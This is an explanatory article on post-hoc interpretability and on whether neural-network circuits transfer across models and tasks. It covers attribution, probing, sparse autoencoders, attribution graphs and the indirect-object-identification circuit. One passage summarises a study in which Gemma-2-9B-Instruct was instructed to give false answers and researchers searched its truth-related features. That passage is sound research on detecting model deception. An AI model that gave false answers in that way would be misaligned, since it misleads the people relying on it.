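# Post-hoc interpretability and whether circuits transfer across models and tasks

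## What is post-hoc interpretability, and what would it mean for a circuit to transfer?

Post-hoc interpretability is the study of a machine-learning model after training to explain how it produces its outputs. It is needed because nobody writes down the rules that a neural network follows. A developer chooses a design, a body of data and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts the network's weights, which may number in the billions, until the outputs fit the data. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Anyone who wants to know the rules has to recover them from the weights and from the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output.

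One of the main products of post-hoc interpretability is the circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for one behaviour. Researchers usually find a circuit in one model, on one task. The question of transfer is whether they can learn anything from it about other models or tasks, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as "the same circuit".

### Explaining a finished model or building a readable one

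The alternative to post-hoc work is to design a network so that an explanation comes with each prediction. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, sort such designs into five types, according to whether the explanation consists of the contributions of parts of the input, transparent functions, human-understandable concepts, comparisons with representative cases, or logical rules. In a simple design of the first type the output is a weighted sum,

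f(x) = α₁(x)·x₁ + … + α_N(x)·x_N + φ₀,

where the x's are features of the input, φ₀ is a constant and the network itself computes the coefficients α. The user reads off the coefficients along with the answer. A post-hoc method starts instead from a network that already exists and adds a separate procedure for explaining it.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) drew a related contrast between transparency ("how does the model work?") and post-hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?"). A model is transparent as a whole if a person can step through the entire calculation in reasonable time. It is transparent in its parts if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The learning algorithm can also be transparent, if one can prove something about it, such as that training will reach a unique solution. Lipton's examples of post-hoc explanation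 are looser: a verbal justification, a picture of what a network has learned, a list of similar past cases, or a saliency map, which marks the pixels that would most change the output if altered.

Post-hoc explanation works on opaque models without reducing their accuracy, a large practical advantage that Lipton repeated in the 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Building interpretability into a model has tended to reduce performance. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that many attempts to train networks directly for interpretable activations produced networks that performed worse than ordinary ones. But post-hoc explanations can mislead. Changing a single pixel may yield a very different saliency map, and a developer who tunes explanations to please people may end up, deliberately or not, with explanations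 that are plausible but false.

Circuit research does not fit neatly into this scheme. It is post-hoc as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines the term, because it needs no retraining. But it aims to explain what a model's parts do, which Lipton treats as a matter of transparency. Lipton allowed for such cases and called the division "not absolute". Here, "post-hoc" refers only to when the analysis happens.

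A circuit also has a wider scope than a saliency map, which concerns a single input. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish explaining why a model made one particular decision from explaining how it solved a general class of problems, and they use "mechanistic interpretability" only for the second. A circuit is supposed to hold for a whole class of inputs, so it is reasonable to ask how wide that class is and whether the circuit also holds in other models.

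### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence on transfer comes from language models, and nearly all of those are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Given the text "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model predicts "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI.

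The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, called its embedding. From then on it keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back to it. If h is the stream before a layer, the layer computes

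h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

with some rescaling steps left out. At any depth, therefore, the stream is just the embedding plus everything that earlier components have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Attn stands for a set of attention heads that work in parallel. A head is the component that moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights that sum to one across that position and the earlier ones, then copies over a mixture of their information in those proportions. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head copies from and what it copies depend on separate sets of learned weights, so a researcher can study them separately. At the final "to" of the example, a head might put most of its weight on "Mary" and copy information about that name to the end of the sentence.

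The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The numbers in the middle are the neurons' activations, and a block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron in effect detects a pattern in the stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present.

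After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum and the final matrix acts on each term separately, each logit is also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes it as one contribution from every head, one from every MLP block and one from the original embedding. A researcher can thus calculate how much a particular head added directly to the logit for "Mary". The head can also affect the logit indirectly, because later components take its output as input, and measuring that indirect effect requires experiments.

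This design matters for transfer because two networks may carry the same information in the residual stream and yet look unrelated when someone compares their activations number by number. If someone rotated the whole stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the numbers in the stream would change but the model would behave exactly as before. Neurons can't be rotated freely in this way because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, this makes a single neuron more likely to have a meaning of its own.

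### Features, circuits and the universality hypothesis

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally. Often this representation is a direction in activation space, a particular combination of neurons or stream dimensions, and activations that extend further along it indicate that the property is more strongly present. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing a feature's activation should change the behaviour associated with the property. A single neuron can be a feature, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

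A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that accounts for some behaviour. Its nodes are either components, such as heads and MLP blocks, or features, and its edges are the paths along which one node affects another. To find the circuit behind a general ability, researchers have to specify the behaviour with a set of example inputs. For instance, they used sentences like the one above to find the circuit for IOI in a small language model, which is a set of attention heads. A different set of examples could in principle give a different circuit.

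*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image recognition, is the best-known statement of the idea that circuits should recur. It makes three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. The first is that features are the basic units of networks and that people can understand them. The second is that features connect through weights to form circuits, which people can also understand. The third, called the universality hypothesis, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The essay models these claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's third claim turned out to be badly wrong.

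The essay offers detailed evidence for the first two claims from one network, the image classifier InceptionV1. Some neurons in an early layer respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. These neurons form families in which each responds to a different orientation, so when the researchers rotated an image, one neuron's response faded as the next one's rose. The images they generated to activate such a neuron as strongly as possible contained curves, as did the photographs that activated it most.

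The weights showed how the network builds these detectors. A five-by-five grid of weights connects a simpler curve detector in the preceding layers to a later one of the same orientation. The positive weights follow the shape of the curve, so the later neuron responds when short pieces of curve line up. Simpler detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it. To check this account, the researchers used it to set a curve detector's weights by hand, and the result closely mimicked the original. Other circuits in the same network detect a car from windows above and wheels below, or process left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways that later merge.

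The third claim had much less support. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and also in models trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They called this evidence "anecdotal", and it covered only a couple of simple visual features, not circuits. They wrote that showing that circuits recur would require finding matching features over several layers of several models, and then the same pattern of weights between them. They also warned against relying on correlation, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will tend to fire on the same pictures even though they are different features.

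The third claim matters because it determines how useful the other two are beyond the model studied. If it holds in a strong form, researchers could compile what Olah and colleagues imagined as "a kind of 'periodic table of visual features'" and consult it for every new network. If it is mostly false, each model needs its own analysis, and researchers would do best to concentrate on a few important models and hope that their developers do not replace them every year. If it is partly true, some findings apply to other models and others have to be worked out again. How far the claim holds also determines whether small models are useful stand-ins for large ones. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) gives an early reason for caution. It studied small networks trained on the same mathematical problems, and reverse-engineering one of them was not enough to understand how they behave in general.

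If software could find circuits quickly, researchers could run it again on each new model, and it would matter much less if circuits turned out not to transfer. But it seems right that they would still need some account of which circuits are alike, as Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. The evidence so far is narrow. Sharkey and colleagues noted in early 2025 that the vast majority of findings came from three broad kinds of model: convolutional image networks, text models built like BERT, and text models built like GPT.

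### What may vary and what may stay the same

"The circuit transfers" is an incomplete statement until one adds what changed and what stayed the same.

Some changes produce a different network. The smallest is a change of seed, the random starting point of training, with the design and data held fixed. Networks taken from early and late in the same training run also have different weights. Models of different sizes have different numbers of layers and heads, so their layers can't be paired one to one and researchers have to compare them by relative depth. A change of model family, say from Pythia to Qwen, alters the developer, the training recipe, the data and the details of the design all at once, so researchers can't tell from the comparison alone which of these caused a difference. Other changes affect only the network's input: a new task, a new wording of the same task, or the same task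 in another language.

The least demanding answer to what stays the same is the behaviour, such as two models both answering "Mary". This tells us little about how the models work inside, just as two programs may return the same sorted list although one repeatedly picks out the smallest item and the other merges sorted halves. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) explains, in terms cognitive scientists take from David Marr, that two systems can agree at the computational level, by solving the same problem, but differ at the algorithmic level, in the steps they use.

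The second thing that may persist is the algorithm, which is what most people have in mind when they hope that circuits are universal. The third is the representation, the directions in which the network encodes its features. The rotation described above changes every direction but preserves the algorithm, so a direction copied from one model into another may not encode any feature there.

The fourth is the component, the individual head or neuron. When only the input changes, a given head, such as head 5 in layer 9, either takes part in both tasks or does not. Comparing components between two networks requires a rule for matching them because, as Trott observes, the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Even when two networks share a design and differ only in their random seed, two heads having the same number is no evidence that they correspond. Trott treats shared function as the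 minimum for calling two circuits the same, and lists other ways they may be alike: their position in the network, when they form in training, how they connect to other parts, and where they lie in the space of weights.

Trott's own experiment shows that models can share an algorithm but implement it in different components. It examined attention heads that, at each token, attend to the token just before it. Language models use these heads as the first step in continuing a repeated sequence, because a model that has recorded which token preceded which can predict "Obama" after a second "Barack". Trott took nine seeds of each of four sizes of Pythia, a suite of English language models released for research, ran them on ten short stories, and calculated the average share of each head's attention that went to the preceding token. Strongly specialised heads appeared in all the models after about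 a thousand training steps, but their location was less consistent. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

A researcher who noted the head's address in one of the layer-3 seeds would find a different head at that address in a layer-4 seed, but could find the right head in both by looking for "a head that attends one token back". Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what their output does in later layers, so the result shows that the seeds share this step but leaves open whether they share the rest of the circuit.

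## What can each technique show about a trained model?

Each post-hoc technique, like Trott's attention scores, gives only a partial view of a model. This matters for transfer because two models that look alike under one technique may still work differently.

### Input attribution

Input attribution divides one prediction among the parts of the input, such as the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. The researcher supplies the model, the input and a stand-in for missing information, and gets one number per part.

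Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the best-known method, SHAP. It adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine that the model learns the values of the input features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the model's expected output when its value becomes known, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order:

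φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here N is the set of all n features, and v(S) is the expected output given the values of the features in S. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of effects, only this one meets three conditions. The effects must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The number of sets S doubles with each extra feature, so software estimates the values from samples, often assuming that the features are independent.

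The theorem leaves open the choice of v, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, and that choice affects the answer. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example. A model has two on-off features. When feature 1 is on, the output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2. When feature 1 is off, the output is 3/2 if feature 2 is on and −1/2 if it is off. When both are on, feature 1 alone determines the output, yet its SHAP value is zero. The average output is 3/4, so learning feature 1 first raises the expectation by 1/4, to 1. Learning it second lowers the expectation by 1/4, from 5/4 to 1, and the two changes cancel. Feature 2, which makes no difference here, gets 1/4. These values correctly describe changes in the average output, but they would mislead a user who wanted to know which feature decided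 this case.

Integrated gradients, the other widely used method, starts from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change after a tiny change in each input. Gradients alone can miss a cause. Take f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that raised the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

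IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), and 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate them.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley rule can disagree even on a trivial function. Suppose the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, and the baseline is zero for both. For the input x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients attributes the entire change in output to x₁, while the Shapley rule attributes half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

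Attributions also do not reliably predict how the output would change if the input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to the change in the model's output from a baseline and which treat non-interacting features separately. They proved that, for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, a user of such a method may do no better than random guessing at whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, because many pairs of models share the same attributions but respond in opposite ways. The theorem concerns the worst case, but the researchers also found failures on eight standard datasets. To find out what happens when a feature changes, it is often better to change the feature and run the model again.

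Input attribution has a deeper limitation for studying transfer. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same outputs on all inputs receive the same attributions, even if they compute those outputs differently. This requirement is sensible for assigning credit to inputs, but it means that integrated gradients cannot distinguish two algorithms that compute the same function.

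### Probing

Probing looks inside the network. A researcher runs the model on labelled inputs, for instance true and false statements, records the activation vector h at one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from it. A linear probe computes

p(true) = σ(w · h + b),

where training sets w and b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher gets an accuracy on new examples and a direction, w, along which the two classes differ.

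A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned instead of what the model represents. The probe can succeed by memorising which words go with which label, so researchers also train it on control tasks that give each word type a random label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes this check and a second one, which removes the probe's direction from the activations and measures how much the model's performance drops. Any causal claim requires an intervention like the second check, because information may be decodable from a layer without the model using it. Activation patching is another such intervention, which replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another input.

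*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in image transformers that count objects, how well a probe could read the count from activations did not reliably show whether those activations affected the answer. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions affected the answer, although a probe could recover the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at these positions, but they had no causal effect on the answer, apparently because the count had already moved to the position where the model produces its output.

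The gap between decodability and use can also vary by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a term's broader category is linearly decodable in four language models, and whether the directions found could control the models' word predictions. The category was decodable in all four. Two Llama models scored fairly well on both tests, but Qwen3 14B often showed weak control despite reasonable decoding accuracy. A researcher who only probed these models might have concluded that they all handle categories in the same way.

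A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. *Representation in large language models* (2025) therefore treats failure as poor evidence that the information is missing, although researchers often draw that conclusion, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes. A more powerful probe would miss less but would be more likely to compute the answer itself.

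### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only the features a researcher chose to look for. Examining neurons one by one does not require choosing features in advance, but it fails to list a model's features if there are more of them than neurons, which is called superposition. A model can represent features this way as long as only a few are active at once.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features, whose directions point 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the right feature exactly. If all three are active with strength 1, they cancel out and the layer's activation is zero. So overlapping features interfere little with each other when most are inactive most of the time, which is plausible for language because any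 given topic comes up rarely.

If networks do this, older methods such as principal component analysis will not recover the features, because, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, they cannot find more directions than there are dimensions. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for this reason. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites an activation vector h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. An encoder computes how active each entry is, and a decoder rebuilds the vector:

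f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary direction, and the matching number in f is its strength. A common loss for training is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|,

with the columns of W_dec held to a fixed length so that the SAE cannot evade the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging the columns. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity. Without the second term, a dictionary with more entries than the layer has dimensions could rebuild h perfectly in endlessly many ways, most of them meaningless. Sparsity selects the rewritings that use few entries, which are the ones the superposition hypothesis predicts. Some designs drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest entries.

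The result is a dictionary of features, often many thousands of them, and a record of which are active at each token. A researcher, or more often another language model, then labels each feature based on the passages that activate it most.

An SAE's reconstruction loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which inserting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The pressure for sparsity can also distort the dictionary. For example, a feature for words beginning with "e" may skip "elephant" because a separate elephant feature already covers it. The features also depend on the training text, and SAEs trained on ordinary text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had them. These problems have helped revive interest in studying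 neurons directly.

### The test on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual SAE scores reveal when a network has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version was the model before its first training step. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, keeping the trained word embeddings in one of the two. As a control, they fed the trained model a fresh random vector in place of each token.

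To score a feature, a large Llama model wrote a description of what activates it, then used that description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the right ones. In Pythia-6.9b, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The SAEs also often reconstructed the two networks' activations with similar accuracy. The gap was wider in the smallest models, where random networks scored lower.

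A random network still carries much information about its input. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, and the description will predict its activity well, even though the network never learned anything about Tuesdays. Heap and colleagues found a difference between random and trained networks that the standard scores did not capture. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas later layers of the trained networks had features that responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features.

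The scores measure how easy a feature is to describe. A high average is no evidence that the model learned the feature or uses it in computation. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs recovered much more structure from trained networks than from random ones, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. They recommend routinely using a random network as a baseline. This baseline would also be useful when comparing SAE features across models, since two networks that process the same text could have similar features for reasons unrelated to training.

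A feature that the model learned may still play no part in a particular behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) combined an SAE with a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to give false answers about factual statements. They ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 on both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the answers, against 6% for features that only matched the probe and 1% for random ones. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5%. Removing the shared features did not make the model honest, and most of the flips went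 from "True" to "False".

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE lists the features present at a layer but does not show how earlier features produce later ones. The MLP blocks are the main obstacle, because a typical SAE feature combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. One feature's effect on another therefore depends on everything else that is active.

In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to rebuild its own input. The transcoder uses a wider layer with few active features, and a researcher can study these features in place of the block's neurons.

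Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can contribute to the outputs of its own layer's MLP block and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, then

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ)), ŷ(ℓ) = Σ over k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k),

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and ŷ(ℓ) approximates the MLP block's output. As with an SAE, the loss combines reconstruction error with a penalty on activity. Replacing all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with the largest such transcoder gave the same top next token on about half of a varied set of prompts, which excluded those the original model got wrong or found very easy.

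To study one prompt, the researchers add corrections for the remaining errors and hold the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the direct effects between its features are linear. An attribution graph shows these effects. Its nodes are the active features, input tokens, error corrections and possible outputs. The edge from a source s to a target t has the value a_s · w_(s→t), the source's activity times the strength of the connection, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software prunes the graph to the most influential nodes.

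Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contained both a memorised link between the two cities and a longer route through Texas, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin".

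The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. The researchers then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step matters, because the result would be hard to explain if the model only used a memorised link from Dallas to Austin.

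Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. One reason is that the method holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It omits the interesting step, where the model finds the word that followed "Aunt" earlier.

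The replacement model may also reach the right output through different steps than the original. When a model passes a feature through several layers, strengthening it each time, a cross-layer transcoder can collapse the whole chain into one early feature. This makes the graph easier to read but misrepresents the original steps. Ameisen and colleagues found that disturbing a feature had similar effects in both models one layer later, but that the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

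Graphs are also difficult to compare. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Two graphs can therefore contain different features even when the model does much the same thing on both prompts, so the researchers had to group related features by hand. Wider use of the method may show how serious this problem is. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, several groups have re-implemented the method, and a public library supports small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

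### The case against post-hoc explanation

Some researchers think this effort should go into building readable models instead. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be the model itself and nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its users may not know where. Opacity may also bring little benefit, since a short list of rules often predicts about as well as a complicated model on tables of meaningful data, such as criminal records. Rudin concludes that developers should use a readable model when a decision affects someone's liberty or health.

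Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025), in *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason: post-hoc methods systematically disagree about the same prediction by the same model. They propose neural networks that are interpretable by design, rather than a return to rule lists and other traditional models.

Rudin's case for readable models is strongest for tabular data, where such models are available, but no rule list can hold a conversation or write software. Capable models already exist and many people depend on them, so someone has to study them as they are. If a deployed language model behaves badly, examining a readable replacement might reveal little about the cause, because the replacement has different weights and may not have the same fault.

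Rudin's point about faithfulness still applies to circuits and attribution graphs, which leave out much of the computation. But an incomplete explanation can be correct about the parts it covers, and researchers can check some of those parts by intervening on the original model, as they did with Texas and California. The objection is stronger when someone relies on an explanation without such a check, or needs assurance about every input. A method that satisfactorily explains a quarter of prompts is useful for research but is not enough to certify a model as safe.

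Designing a network to explain itself does not guarantee a true explanation either. Ji and colleagues favour such designs but acknowledge that a network trained to output each feature's contribution may produce unstable or meaningless numbers unless its designers add constraints.

Researchers are still working on readable language models, hoping that a network with fewer active parts or connections will be easier to analyze. Barez and colleagues list several approaches, including training with few active features, few nonzero weights, or sparse attention. Early attempts reduced performance, and superposition often returned. According to Sharkey and colleagues, it may be cheaper to train an existing model further for readability than to start from scratch. Even if this succeeds, two readable models could still solve the same task with different algorithms, and researchers would have to compare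 them to find out.

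## How is a circuit found and tested?

The best-known circuit is the one for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked it out largely by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), and later researchers have used it to check their automated methods for finding circuits.

### The prompts and the measurement

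Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. A typical result is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They scored the model by the logit difference:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John").

Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as likely. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The logit difference reveals little about how the model knows that a name comes next, because that knowledge raises both logits.

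The method also needs a corrupted prompt, which resembles the clean one but lacks the information that determines the answer. Wang and colleagues used the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". A name should still come next, but no name repeats, so nothing rules one out. Comparing the two prompts will not reveal how the model handles what they share, such as their grammar. The corrupted prompt therefore helps to define the task. To find the circuit for predicting that a name comes next, rather than which name, a researcher would need a different corrupted prompt.

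### Activation patching

Activation patching takes three runs of the model. The researcher runs a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt, storing the activations from each, then reruns one prompt with a single activation replaced by its counterpart from the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two directions of patching. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

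Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The researcher reruns the clean prompt with one head's output taken from the corrupted run, and the difference falls to 3. The head's effect is

(4 − 3) / (4 − 0) = 25%.

The researcher also denoises that head by rerunning the corrupted prompt with the head's clean output, which raises the difference from 0 to 0.4, or 10% of the gap. Noising and denoising can give different figures because components interact. If either of two heads can supply the name, noising one changes nothing, but denoising one restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising one removes the answer, and denoising one doesn't restore it.

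A researcher can replace an activation with its value on another prompt, as in the example (resample ablation), with its average over many prompts (mean ablation), or with zero (zero ablation). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain why the choice matters. Suppose a head's output always carries the information "a name comes next" and, on this prompt, also "the name is Mary". Replacing the output with its average over prompts with other names, or with its value on one such prompt, keeps the first piece of information and removes the second. Replacing it with zero removes both. Zero is also an arbitrary value that the model may rarely produce, and later components may rely on the head's usual output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation and used mean ablation instead.

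### Working back from the output

Patching a head's whole output mixes its direct effect on the answer with its indirect effects through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate them. It works as follows:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and store all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with every head frozen at its clean output, except the sender, which gets its corrupted output. MLP blocks recompute as usual.
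3. Record what the chosen receiver, such as a later head or the end of the residual stream, would now take in.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, give the receiver that recorded input, and let everything after it recompute.

The drop in the logit difference in the last run measures the sender's effect through that receiver. Freezing the other heads blocks every route through them.

Wang and colleagues first took the end of the residual stream as the receiver, to find heads that act on the answer directly. Only a few late heads had large effects, and three of them, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10, raised the logit difference. At the final "to", these three heads put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary". The researchers called them name-mover heads and tested whether they copy what they attend to by feeding names through their output weights. The same name was among the top five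 predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other late heads, called negative name movers, lowered the logit of the name they attended to. The researchers speculated that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head's attention depends on how a query, computed at the current position, compares with keys computed at earlier ones, so the researchers patched earlier heads to see which ones most affected the name movers through their queries. These were four heads in layers 7 and 8, which attend mainly from the final "to" back to the second "John". Patching them made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers named the four S-inhibition heads because they suppress attention to the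 subject. Further patching showed that these heads send two signals, the subject's identity and its position in the sentence, and that the position signal has more than twice the effect.

The inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so that position must already contain information that the name is a repeat. Path patching into the inhibition heads identified two kinds of head. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend to the word just after the first "John", and depend on still earlier heads that attend one token back. They normally help a model continue a repeated sequence, but in this circuit their output mainly indicates where the first "John" was.

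From input to output, the circuit detects the repeated name, suppresses attention to it, and copies the remaining name. It contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Most of these heads matter at only one position in the sentence, so the circuit uses 1.1% of the possible pairs of a head and a position.

Wang and colleagues found the seventh class unexpectedly when they disabled all three name movers. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying, so the team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. It is unclear why the backup heads exist. One guess is that random parts of GPT-2 were switched off during training, which would have encouraged redundancy.

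### What a circuit has to pass

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues disabled every head outside it by replacing each head's output with its average over corrupted prompts from the same template. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's performance. This percentage is the circuit's faithfulness score.

That test concerns sufficiency, whether the circuit can do the job without the rest of the model. Necessity is the reverse, whether the model does worse when the circuit is gone. Removing any large set of components will do some damage, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of components:

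necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

For example, if a hypothetical model answers 90% of questions correctly when intact, 80% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (80 − 20)/90, or about 67%. This kind of test can mislead when backup components take over for the removed ones. In GPT-2 small, the three name movers normally do much of the copying, yet removing them barely reduces performance.

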